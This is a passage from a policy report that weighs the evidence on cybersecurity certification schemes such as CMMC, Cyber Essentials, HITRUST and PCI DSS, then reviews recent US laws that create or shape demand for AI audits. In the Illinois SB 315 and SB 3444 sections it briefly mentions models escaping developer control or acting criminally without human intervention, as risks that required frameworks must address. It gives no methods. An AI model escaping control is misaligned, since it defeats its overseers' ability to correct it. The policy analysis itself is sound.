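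In the middle case, researchers would expect only about 46 breaches in one group and 23 in the other. They could instead follow about 470 organizations in each group for five years. The roughly 2,000 defense contractors with CMMC certificates would be slightly too few for a one-year study, even if the uncertified firms in the comparison group were otherwise identical to them. Counting minor incidents would reduce the number of organizations needed, but a scheme that prevents minor incidents may do little to prevent serious ones.

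### Cyber Essentials

The British government has backed a certification scheme, Cyber Essentials, since June 2014. It grew out of a government security agency's investigation into attacks on several large organizations. The agency concluded that at least one of five basic controls would have stopped each attack from progressing. The controls cover firewalls, secure settings, user access, malware and software updates.

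To get the basic certificate, an organization answers an online questionnaire, a board member signs it, and an outside certification body reviews the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent tests on a sample of the organization's systems. Both certificates last a year. Since 2014 the central government has required certification for some contracts, particularly those that involve personal information or certain IT services.

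The purchasing rule created demand for certification. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which Britain's technology department commissioned from a consultancy, reports that certifications rose from 500 a month in January 2017 to more than 3,500 in February 2024. In its survey, 35 percent of current and former certificate holders said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it. By then the scheme had more than 340 certification bodies and 900 assessors.

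Take-up is still low outside that market. About 31,000 organizations held a certificate in early 2024, fewer than 1 percent of those eligible, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. Joseph Jarnecki, a researcher at the defense think tank RUSI, told the publication that such low take-up made it hard to know whether the scheme was value for money. Certification reached 31 percent of large businesses but only 0.2 percent of those with fewer than ten employees. Getting certified, including putting the controls in place, cost an average of about £1,900 for the smallest firms and £31,500 for large ones.

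There is reasonable evidence that the controls work when an organization applies them properly. DSIT cites research by Such and colleagues, who found in 2015 that the controls mitigated 99 percent of 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. In a 2019 study of 20 small and medium-sized firms, the same controls fully mitigated 69 percent of 137 vulnerabilities and partly mitigated another 29 percent. These studies didn't test the certificate itself, and they don't show how many certified firms keep the controls running all year or how many attacks begin with vulnerabilities like these.

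The consultants who carried out the official evaluation decided against measuring successful attacks because attacks may be infrequent and organizations may not disclose them. Instead, they surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organizations that had never been certified. Among certificate holders, 82 percent were confident that the controls had improved their protection. But certificate holders thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls without the scheme, in which case the certificate added little.

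The comparison between the two groups is weak. Certification bodies passed the survey on to their own clients, while only 6 percent of the uncertified organizations the consultants telephoned took part. The consultants adjusted the results for size and region but did not otherwise match similar organizations. Uncertified organizations were about as confident in their security as certified ones, and the consultants attributed this to overconfidence among the uncertified. That may be right, since some certificate holders said the certification process had revealed weaknesses they had not known about. But if confidence is a poor guide to security among uncertified organizations, confidence among certified ones is hard to treat as evidence of protection.

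The most useful finding may be that certificate holders were more concerned about an attack, rating their concern at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for the others. Certification could have made them more alert, or worried organizations could have been more likely to seek it.

### Where the 92 percent figure comes from

British officials often support Cyber Essentials with a much more impressive number. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech marking the scheme's tenth anniversary, cybersecurity minister Feryal Clark cited data showing that certified organizations were 92 percent less likely to make an insurance claim, and concluded that "Cyber Essentials is working."

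In *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, Anne W, who heads industry assurance at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes that the data came from the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. The post does not give the number of claims or mention any adjustment for size, industry or earlier breaches.

The figure has risen quickly.

| Year published | Reported difference for certified organizations |
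|---|---|
| 2022 | 60 percent less likely to need to claim (small and medium-sized firms) |
| 2023 | 80 percent fewer claims |
| 2024 | 92 percent less likely to claim |

The first figure appeared in the NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022) and the latest in its *Annual Review 2024* (2024). If the three figures are comparable, certified organizations' claim rate fell from 40 percent of other organizations' rate to 8 percent in two years. The scheme's five basic controls stayed the same over that time, although officials review the detailed requirements every year. The drop seems at least as likely to reflect a change in which firms the insurer compared, or in how those firms used their policies, as a sudden gain in security.

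DSIT describes the comparison group for the 80 percent figure as organizations that had the same insurance policy but no certificate. This is a better comparison than the whole economy, because both groups could claim on the same terms. But the certified firms got the policy free, and the others must have obtained it some other way, probably by buying it. Firms that buy cyber insurance may expect trouble and are unlikely to forget they have it, while firms that received £25,000 of cover with their certificate may forget about it or decide that a small loss isn't worth a claim.

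The free policy is available only to British organizations with annual turnover below £20 million that certify their whole organization. AIG is the insurer, according to *Cyber Liability Insurance* from IASME, the company that runs the scheme. Firms with other cover can opt out. A certified firm with a second, larger policy might claim on that one after a serious attack, and the free policy's insurer would never learn of the loss. The figure therefore excludes large firms and describes only part of the scheme, since 55 percent of certificate holders in DSIT's survey said they had qualified for the free insurance and accepted it.

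Chance is a less serious problem than selection. Even if the 92 percent difference came from only two claims in one group and 25 in another of the same size, the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction would run from about 66 to 98 percent. Selection, meaning that careful firms are more likely to choose certification, probably doesn't explain the whole difference either. If careless firms are three times as likely to file a claim as careful ones, selection alone can produce a gap of at most 67 percent, and only if every certified firm is careful and every other firm is careless. The controls may therefore have prevented some claims, but no one can estimate how many from the published figures.

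Later accounts overstate what the data show. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme*, an official overview, attributes the 92 percent difference to organizations that have the "controls in place". But the insurer's data groups firms by whether they have a certificate, and many uncertified firms have the controls too. In the 2024 survey report, 62 percent of medium-sized and large businesses said they had all five controls, far more than said they followed Cyber Essentials.

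The scheme's other main success story involves St. James's Place, a wealth management company that required its more than 2,800 partner firms to get Cyber Essentials Plus. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* credits this requirement with reducing security incidents by around 80 percent. *Ten years of Cyber Essentials*, in the British trade magazine Government Technology, dates the requirement to 2023. Because all partners had to certify, the reduction cannot be explained by careful firms volunteering first. However, attacks on similar firms might have fallen in the same period, or the company might have introduced other protections at the same time. Comparing the partners with similar firms that had no such requirement would help to separate these explanations.

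Britain could run a much better test. Its register of certified organizations is already public, so insurers could match it to their claims records and compare certified and uncertified customers with the same size, industry, cover and claims history. Detecting a fall in yearly risk from 2 to 1 percent would require 2,300 certified organizations. The scheme has more than 13 times that many, although no single insurer covers all of them.

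### When the certifier counts the breaches

HITRUST, a US company whose certification is common in health care, publishes a similar figure. According to its 2025 Trust Report, 99.41 percent of HITRUST-certified environments had no reported breach in 2024. An environment is the set of systems that an assessor examined, which may be only a small part of a company. A breach elsewhere in the company doesn't count against the certificate.

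HITRUST's breach rate of 0.59 percent sounds less impressive next to the rate for hospitals in general. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) collected 938 breaches at more than 5,000 US hospitals between 2005 and 2013. That is about 2 percent of hospitals a year, so roughly 98 percent had no recorded breach in an average year, whatever their security was like. HITRUST's rate is still lower, but it covers a different period and counts sets of systems instead of whole hospitals. A large hospital has many more places where a breach can happen than one certified billing system.

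HITRUST also depends on clients to report their breaches, and it has a commercial interest in a low breach rate. The published rate may still be accurate. Most certifiers don't publish one, and a sudden rise would be a useful warning. But the rate has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether certification reduces breaches.

A certifier could use its own files to test whether firms that pass its assessment have fewer breaches. Firms that barely passed are probably similar to firms that barely failed. If those that passed then had fewer breaches, either the pass mark separates good security from bad or certification itself helps. If the two groups had the same breach rate, buyers would have little reason to prefer one to the other. The test would need many firms near the pass mark, and some that failed would fix their problems and pass soon afterwards.

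### The payment card standard

Visa, Mastercard and other card companies require businesses that handle card data to follow a common security standard, PCI DSS. Large merchants hire an outside assessor or use a trained internal one. After a theft of card data, an investigator examines whether the business met the standard at the time.

In 2009 a Visa executive said that no breached business had been found to be compliant with the payment card security standard when the breach happened. But some breached businesses had recently passed an assessment, so the statement is weaker evidence for the standard than it seems. Heartland Payment Systems, a payment processor, passed in April 2008, the same year thieves were stealing the details of about 130 million cards from it. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies after Heartland disclosed the breach in January 2009. The retailer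 Target passed in September 2013, about two months before attackers began stealing card numbers from its stores.

The claim becomes circular when investigators search for violations after a breach and reclassify the business as non-compliant if they find any. The standard has more than 200 detailed requirements, and a business has to meet all of them all the time. Suppose a determined investigator would find at least one violation at 90 percent of the businesses that had passed. Then 90 percent of breached businesses would be found non-compliant even if the violations had nothing to do with the breaches. To learn whether violations are more common at breached businesses, the card companies would also have to investigate a random sample of businesses that had not been breached.

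Defenders of the standard can answer that an assessment covers a short period and that businesses let their security slip afterwards. If investigators are right that a particular violation let the attackers in, the standard contained the right precaution, but the assessment missed the violation or was out of date. Either way, the certificate was a poor guide for a bank or customer who relied on it. The fair way to judge an audit scheme is to classify every firm by the status it held the day before a breach.

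### What hospitals got from security spending

Miller and Tucker found that hospitals with encryption software did not have fewer publicized breaches. Angst and colleagues asked whether the benefit of security technology depends on how seriously a hospital adopts it. They distinguished symbolic adopters, which buy security systems mainly to look responsible, from substantive adopters, which make the systems part of their daily work.

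The researchers used a statistical model to sort thousands of hospitals into two groups with different patterns of breaches over time, and interpreted the groups from the hospitals' characteristics. They did not visit the hospitals to check what each was using. Symbolic adopters tended to be smaller, older and part of smaller health systems, so it is difficult to separate the effect of symbolic adoption from the effect of being a small, old hospital.

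Buying more security systems did not by itself reduce breaches at hospitals. In the University of Notre Dame's *Greater IT security does not equal fewer cyberattacks for hospitals, study shows*, Angst argued that symbolic adopters could not use their technology effectively. Block, a co-author, compared symbolic adoption to buying a home alarm for its lawn sign and never turning it on. Angst also argued that substantive adopters had to wait for the benefits.

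*Integrating IT security into corporate culture is hard to do well* (University of Alberta, 2018) reports that hospitals that adopted security only symbolically had fewer breaches than those that adopted it seriously. The researchers say this is because security is difficult to integrate into an organization and the effort pays off only in the long run. Smaller hospitals may also have had fewer records to lose, and hospitals that actually use their security systems will detect more breaches. A regulator who looked only at the first few years of breach counts could therefore conclude that symbolic adoption works best.

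Kwon and Johnson's *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (2014) bears more directly on government requirements. They found that organizations that invested in security before a failure had fewer failures afterward than those that invested in response to one. Outside pressure weakened this benefit, and Kwon and Johnson concluded that voluntary investments do more good than compulsory ones.

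That result points to a risk with purchasing rules, since a firm forced to buy security may install it without much thought, but it doesn't show that requirements are useless. Firms that invest voluntarily probably have the most to gain and the staff to use the technology well, so we would expect the average benefit to fall when a rule reaches everyone else. A smaller benefit at a firm that would otherwise have done nothing could still be worth the cost.

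Research outside health care also finds that more security spending does not always reduce breaches. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) cites work by Li and colleagues in which security investment reduced breaches at less digital organizations but increased them at highly digital ones. The suggested reason is that skilled attackers see heavy security spending as a sign that there is something worth stealing.

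### Laws that make breaches public

Legislators expected breach notification laws to make firms more careful because firms would fear embarrassment, lost customers and lawsuits. California passed the first such law in the United States in 2002, and every other state had followed by 2018.

In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, Vaaler and Greenwood compared changes in states that had just adopted a notification law with changes in states that had not, using a nonprofit's records of breaches from 2005 to 2019. They found no fall in the number of breaches or records exposed. The result was the same for different kinds of breach, including hacking, and for laws that let victims sue. Losses from identity theft fell in the years up to 2010 but did not change significantly over the whole period.

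Vaaler and Greenwood describe these as precise estimates of no effect rather than inconclusive results. Still, two features of the laws could hide a benefit. Requiring firms to disclose breaches may raise the number recorded even as the actual number falls. The laws also usually protect a state's residents wherever the firm is located, so a national retailer had to comply with California's law even if its home state had none. Firms in the comparison states may therefore have improved their security too.

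Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, avoided the problem of unreported breaches by measuring whether companies took the precaution of keeping their web server software up to date. When a browser requests a web page, the server usually replies with the name and version of its software, and the Internet Archive had saved these replies for years. Murciano-Goroff used them to measure how old the server software was at 213,810 US companies, and confirmed that companies with older software were more likely to suffer a hack and a data breach.

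After California passed its law, companies based there ran server software that was 1.8 to 2.8 percent newer than it would otherwise have been. In one version of the analysis, the average improvement was about ten days. Companies with the most popular websites improved by about a month. Firms outside California with customers in the state also had to comply, so the comparison probably understates the effect. Even so, Murciano-Goroff calls the effect modest.

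The method is more promising than the result. It covers every company with a website, does not depend on the company's honesty or its ability to notice an intruder, and can be repeated every month. A government could use the same approach to check whether firms' security improves after certification and whether it declines once the assessor leaves. However, the method cannot measure security inside a network, and a firm that knew about the test could update its web server and neglect everything else.

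One reason for the weak response may be that customers seldom punish a breached firm. In 2014 Home Depot, a US chain of home improvement stores, disclosed that thieves had taken 56 million card numbers. Hydari and colleagues examined 20 weeks of debit card sales at 302 of its stores. They compared 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, the chain's main rival, with 114 that were farther away. If the breach had made customers angry enough to leave, sales should have fallen more at the stores near a Lowe's, where switching was easier.

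They found no sign of this. The estimate for sales is imprecise, and a fall of around 15 percent would still be consistent with it. The estimate for customer visits is tighter and makes a fall of more than about 5 percent unlikely. The data cover a single company over a short period, and a business choosing a payroll provider may be less forgiving than someone buying paint. But if consumers do not leave after a breach, they are unlikely to reward a shop for a certificate that makes a breach less likely, and demand for audits would have to come from governments, insurers and business customers.

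### Which precautions reduce losses

Certification schemes bundle many precautions, so even a good study of certificates would not show which requirements matter. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2023) reviewed academic and industry studies that measured the effects of individual precautions. Attack surface management consistently ranked first. This means finding the systems a firm exposes to the internet and closing or protecting those it doesn't need to expose. Patch cadence, or how quickly a firm installs security updates, ranked second.

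Insurance claims offer an example of the first. In its 2024 claims report, the cyber insurer Coalition found that customers with a particular Cisco firewall exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim as those without one. The firewall may not have caused all the extra claims, since firms that use it may be larger or run older networks. Woods and Seymour are both affiliated with Coalition, which scans its customers' systems from outside and so has a business interest in the kind of precaution that came first.

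The ranking may also reflect how well researchers can measure each precaution. An insurer can detect an exposed device itself, but it usually learns about staff training or log reviews from a questionnaire the customer fills in. If many customers answer wrongly, a valuable precaution will appear to do little, because the group that claims to have it includes firms that don't. The defense contractors with badly inflated scores show how large such errors can be. Better audits would therefore make the research more accurate and the certificates more reliable.

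Despite these doubts, the findings suggest a way to make audits cheaper and harder to fake. An assessor can check from outside, as often as it likes, whether a firm has exposed systems or runs outdated software, and a second assessor can easily repeat the check. Under the Defense Department's scoring method, a contractor that neither fixes flaws nor scans for vulnerabilities can still score 100 out of 110. A certification scheme based on these findings might refuse to certify a firm with a serious exposed weakness, however good its other records were.

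Insurers are well placed to keep testing which precautions work because they see losses across many firms, but their data is incomplete. In the 2026 UK survey, only 35 percent of medium-sized and large businesses had a specific cyber insurance policy, up from 29 percent a year earlier. Claims data also reveals more about crimes that cost the victim money, such as ransomware and fraud, than about espionage. If a foreign government secretly copies a weapon design from a contractor's network, the country may suffer great harm even though the contractor files no claim.

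## Laws and contracts that create demand for AI audits

Lawmakers writing rules for AI audits have far less data on harm than cyber insurers, who have years of claims to learn from. These lawmakers have mostly borrowed methods that governments already used in cybersecurity. In 2026 California set up a system for approving AI auditors but did not require anyone to hire one. Illinois required the largest developers to hire an auditor every year without setting up an approval system.

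### How SB 813 lost its legal protection

California's SB 813 began in 2025 as a generous safe harbor. The attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), certification would have given defendants an affirmative defense against claims for injury and property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The defense would have covered the developer and anyone else who deployed or used the certified product.

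The committee's staff gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars kills a pedestrian, the family cannot recover damages from the company or the developer. The company would have a reason not to investigate the problem, because knowing more could make its conduct look intentional. The staff also warned of a "check-the-box" approach to safety and expected certifiers to lower their standards as they competed for clients.

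The Consumer Attorneys of California, a trial lawyers' group, made a narrower argument. It pointed out that courts already consider whether a defendant followed industry standards. A developer could therefore cite a certifier's standards in its defense if they were good, the group argued, but victims should not lose their claims because of poor standards. A coalition of consumer and children's groups added that the bill gave the government's regulatory power to private bodies.

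Industry opposed the bill too. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" were unclear, and that the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise to choose certifiers. TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted the state to rely on established standards bodies. The academics and civil society experts who supported the bill argued that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies to regulate. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier itself, and told the staff that it was one of only a handful of organizations likely to qualify.

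In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified product had used due care. This change removed the protection for deployers. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the presumption was later dropped too. The January 2026 version kept certification and added a state commission to oversee it. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) records TechNet's objection that the scheme "lacks clear incentives". The complaint was fair, since developers would have paid for certification and gained no legal benefit, but TechNet had also opposed the version that offered one.

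Legislators then removed the commission. The Chamber of Commerce had argued that no seven people could have enough expertise to set standards for AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. The final bill gave the work to an existing department, the Government Operations Agency. The bill passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6 and the Senate without opposition, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026.

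The one surviving sentence about lawsuits provides that, if someone claims an AI system caused harm, the fact that an auditor examined it under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This adds little if the trial lawyers were right that courts could already consider such evidence. It also applies whether or not the audit was favorable, so a plaintiff could use the audit too, particularly if it listed a weakness the developer had not fixed. A developer that expects a critical report therefore has a legal reason not to request an audit.

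### What California will ask of an IVO

The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an independent verification organization (IVO) as an AI auditor that the state has designated for its expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the application requirements, designation criteria and procedures for suspending an IVO. The law sets no deadline for designating the first one. It also states that nobody has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or operate AI in California.

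The agency's suspension procedures must take account of six problems:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in an application, audit report or required disclosure
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

The 2025 version also allowed revocation if a certified product caused significant harm. This was the only ground tied to what happened after the audit, though it was crude, because even a careful auditor will sometimes approve a product that later fails. A mid-2026 version defined an IVO partly by its ability to assess whether systems achieved "demonstrable outcomes", but the final definition drops that phrase too. Little remains of Hadfield and Clark's plan to make measured outcomes a condition of the license.

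When choosing IVOs, the agency must consider how they handle conflicts of interest. An IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The IVO also must not depend on the company for its operations or management. These rules forbid obvious bribes, but a developer can still choose and replace its IVO, as plants in Gujarat could with their auditors under the old system.

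Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, its funding and any changes to its governance. The law doesn't require IVOs to disclose how many companies they examined, how many had serious deficiencies or how many later suffered an incident. It also doesn't require anyone to repeat a sample of the audits. Without this information, the state can't tell whether an IVO distinguishes safe developers from unsafe ones. The agency could still ask for this information when it writes the criteria.

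The argument for the final law is that an audit means little until someone decides who is competent to conduct it. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued that there were no reliable standards for who is qualified to test advanced AI. According to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, OpenAI and Anthropic backed the bill, although they would prefer a national system. BSA, a software trade group, replied that international standards are still developing and that a separate California regime would add to fragmentation.

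### The register of auditors

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" AI audit in California without joining a public register (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A group that only tests what a model can do might therefore not have to register.

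Auditors must publish the standards they use and the basis for any claims about their accuracy. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and audit firms may not punish employees who do. If the agency finds a violation, it can remove the auditor after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

The most useful rules in AB 1405 concern the audit report, which must describe anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. This makes it harder for a developer to present a narrow examination as general approval. However, the auditor only has to give the report to the client, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it, so a customer may never see these gaps.

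The law also restricts conflicts of interest. An auditor can't examine a system that it designed or operated for the client. It can't assign anyone who worked for the client in the previous 12 months and had an important role there in the subject of the audit. Staff may not look for a job with the client during the audit, but they can take one afterwards. Earlier drafts would have made them wait a year. Dropping the wait matters in a field with few experts, because an auditor who hopes to work for a frontier developer has a reason to please it.

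Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards count as meeting the independence rules and most of the reporting rules. The agency passes complaints about them to the state accountancy board. This exemption avoids duplicate rules and brings in experienced auditors. But the same professional standards govern SOC 2 reports, and the accountants' institute has had to tell reviewers of those reports to look for copied text.

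Auditors join the register by filing their details, without an examination, so registration doesn't show that they are competent. Registration may still be expensive. In 2025 the agency estimated that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If 50 auditors joined and their fees covered the whole cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Large accounting firms could afford that more easily than a small group of AI safety researchers. The state could pay part of the cost, since the law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the register but doesn't require them to cover all of it.

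The two laws may matter more if California later makes audits compulsory. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists several bills that initially required audits but dropped the requirement, including the state's 2025 law on frontier AI transparency. Its staff concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a system for deciding who could audit and by what standards. Trade groups had told legislators that the AI auditing industry was "virtually non-existent". CMMC's defense assessors did not exist either until the government promised to require their services. California has created credentials for AI auditors but has not promised to require audits.

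### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois created demand for AI audits with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which became law on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From January 1, 2028, each must hire an independent third-party auditor every year. Because the computing threshold doesn't measure what a model can do, a developer that found a more efficient way to train a dangerous model could fall outside the law.

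The developer must write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with the law's requirements for the framework, describes any important deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that the process works.

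The developer writes the framework it is audited against. The law specifies the topics the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, but the developer chooses those thresholds. A company that follows its own low standards could therefore get a better report than one that sometimes deviates from ambitious standards. An auditor can recommend better procedures for complying, but the law doesn't require it to certify that the model is safe.

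DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) identifies another weakness. The developer decides what to redact from the report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, then publishes the redacted version and sends the same version to the state. The developer must keep the original and explain its redactions as far as it safely can, but the law gives no state agency an explicit right to see the original. Unless the attorney general obtains the full report some other way, the state may have to enforce the law without seeing the most important findings.

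Under the Illinois law, a developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A million dollars is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers. Embarrassment may deter developers more than the fine, since every large developer will have to publish a report and a missing one will be obvious. The effect could reach beyond Illinois, because a developer is unlikely to keep a separate safety process for one state. Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that legislators estimated Illinois, California and New York together make up about 40 percent of the US AI market.

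### Defenses that need no auditor

Ohio gives firms that follow a cybersecurity framework a legal defense, and other states have considered a similar defense for developers that follow an AI framework. None of the defenses below requires an outside audit.

Texas's law, HB 149, took effect on January 1, 2026. According to DLA Piper (2025), a company sued by the attorney general can avoid liability if it discovers a violation through testing, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. It can also rely on substantial compliance with NIST's risk profile for generative AI or another recognized framework. Private citizens cannot sue under the law, so these protections matter only against the state.

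Texas rewards companies for finding their own violations. This avoids a problem with Utah's cybersecurity law, under which a firm that discovers a threat can lose its defense. The drawback is that the company runs the tests and keeps the records. An outside report might help it persuade a judge, but a well-organized internal file might also help and would be cheaper.

Colorado no longer offers a comparable defense. Its 2024 AI Act required reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems and linked legal protection to recognized risk frameworks. The act was due to take effect on June 30, 2026, but Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement in May (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law drops the duty of care, the annual impact assessments and the affirmative defenses (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*). Without that duty, developers have less need of a defense.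 The new law concentrates on transparency and consumer rights, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

A second Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), offered much broader protection. A frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and followed the protocol. The protocol had to state whether and how the developer would use outside assessors, so a developer could still qualify if it stated that it would use none.

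The bill defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, involving a weapon of mass destruction or criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. Because the protection applied only to these disasters, a careless developer could be liable if its model killed 99 people and injured nobody else, but not if it killed 100. A company that cannot pay for a disaster already has too little reason to prevent one, and the protection would weaken that incentive further, though it might be justified as a way to keep such claims from bankrupting companies.

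Developers could also qualify by agreeing to European Union safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to their models for evaluation. The federal option would at least have brought in an outside examiner, though the developer would not have had to pass the evaluation. Tolomia (2026) reported in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* that OpenAI supported the bill. It has not become law. On May 22, 2026, the Senate sent it back to the committee that assigns bills (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). OpenAI also supported SB 315, which requires an audit but offers no protection from lawsuits.

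| Measure | Status | Effect on the company | Outside audit required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | A court may consider an audit as evidence | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026, audits from 2028 | Penalties for a large developer that skips its audit | Yes, every year |
| Texas HB 149 | In force since January 2026 | A defense against the attorney general | No |
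| Colorado SB 26-189 | Signed May 2026 | No framework defense | No |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Back in committee in May 2026 | No liability for some critical harms | No |

### What federal buyers ask for

Recent federal rules on buying AI mostly ask vendors for documents and leave the testing to agencies.

In April 2025, the White House budget office, OMB, issued memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, which required agencies to protect government data in their contracts, avoid becoming dependent on one vendor and keep the ability to monitor a system's performance and risks. An agency that tests a system for its own purposes can learn things a general certificate would miss, such as whether the system makes mistakes on that agency's forms. But each agency needs skilled staff to run these tests, and several may repeat the same work.

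In December 2025 OMB issued memo M-26-04, which carries out President Trump's order against what he calls "woke AI". Language models sold to the government must be truthful and ideologically neutral. At a minimum, agencies collect the vendor's acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and how the developer tested it, instructions for users, and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies can ask for more detail about training and evaluations. The vendor writes nearly all of this material, so a buyer will learn little from it unless someone checks it. The same was true of the software attestation form that OMB abandoned in January 2026.

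The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, proposed a standard AI clause in March 2026. Its terms included government ownership of data, use of American AI systems and reporting of security incidents. These commitments are useful, especially incident reporting, which could eventually show which systems fail. The proposal did not make an independent safety audit a condition of sale.

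The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 goes further on security. Section 1513 requires the Defense Department to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security requirements for companies that develop or host AI for it. The framework must cover monitoring, model theft, tampering with training data, and risks from suppliers and insiders. The department must also write the requirements into its contracts and build on existing programs such as CMMC.

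Using CMMC would save contractors from learning a new system, and its assessors already know how to examine a network. But the department suspended the wider requirement for outside CMMC assessments in July 2026. If it attaches the AI rules to the program in its current form, many contractors could again submit signed self-assessments as evidence. The department has a good reason to bring back outside assessment for AI first, because a developer with valuable models is a much more attractive target for foreign spies than the average machine shop.

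### New York City's hiring law

New York City has enforced an AI audit requirement since July 2023. Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks job applicants and employees seeking promotion. An employer can't use such a tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool in advance.

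The audit centers on impact ratios. If a tool selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75 (30 divided by 40). Auditors calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, though doing so might invite a discrimination suit. The ratio doesn't measure whether the tool picks good workers.

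Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked whether employers were publishing the audits. They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found 13 notices to applicants and 18 audit reports, so fewer than 5 percent of the employers had posted an audit.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used hiring software at all. Others may have decided that the law did not apply to them, because the city's rules cover a tool only if it replaces human judgment or carries more weight than any other factor in the decision. An employer can therefore exempt itself by concluding that its recruiters treat the score as one consideration among many. Outsiders can't check this, so the researchers could not tell which of these employers were violating the law. They called this result "null compliance".

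The law also gives employers a reason to interpret it narrowly. An employer that decides it is exempt avoids paying for an audit and publishing results that may give rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit. Fines start at up to $500 and rise to $1,500, with each day of use counting as a separate violation. Those fines could become expensive, but few employers had reason to fear that the city would catch them.

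The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that New York City's consumer and worker protection department relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law and received only two in the first two years. Applicants seldom know what software rejected them, and three-quarters of the test calls that state auditors made to the city's 311 line about hiring tools did not reach the right place. The department also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one case of noncompliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

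The state identified only potential violations, and the 32 companies do not represent all employers. But the state found 17 where the regulator had found one, which suggests that much of the silence in the 2024 study could have been noncompliance that nobody was looking for. Neither review measured whether the audits reduced bias in hiring, the outcome the law was meant to improve.

Illinois avoids part of this problem. It has only a handful of large frontier developers to watch, and from January 2027 each must file a disclosure statement with the state. A missing audit will be easier to notice there than among thousands of employers using hidden software. Audit quality will be much harder to judge, because dangerous capabilities have no equivalent of the impact ratio, which another auditor can quickly recalculate.

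### Proposals in Congress

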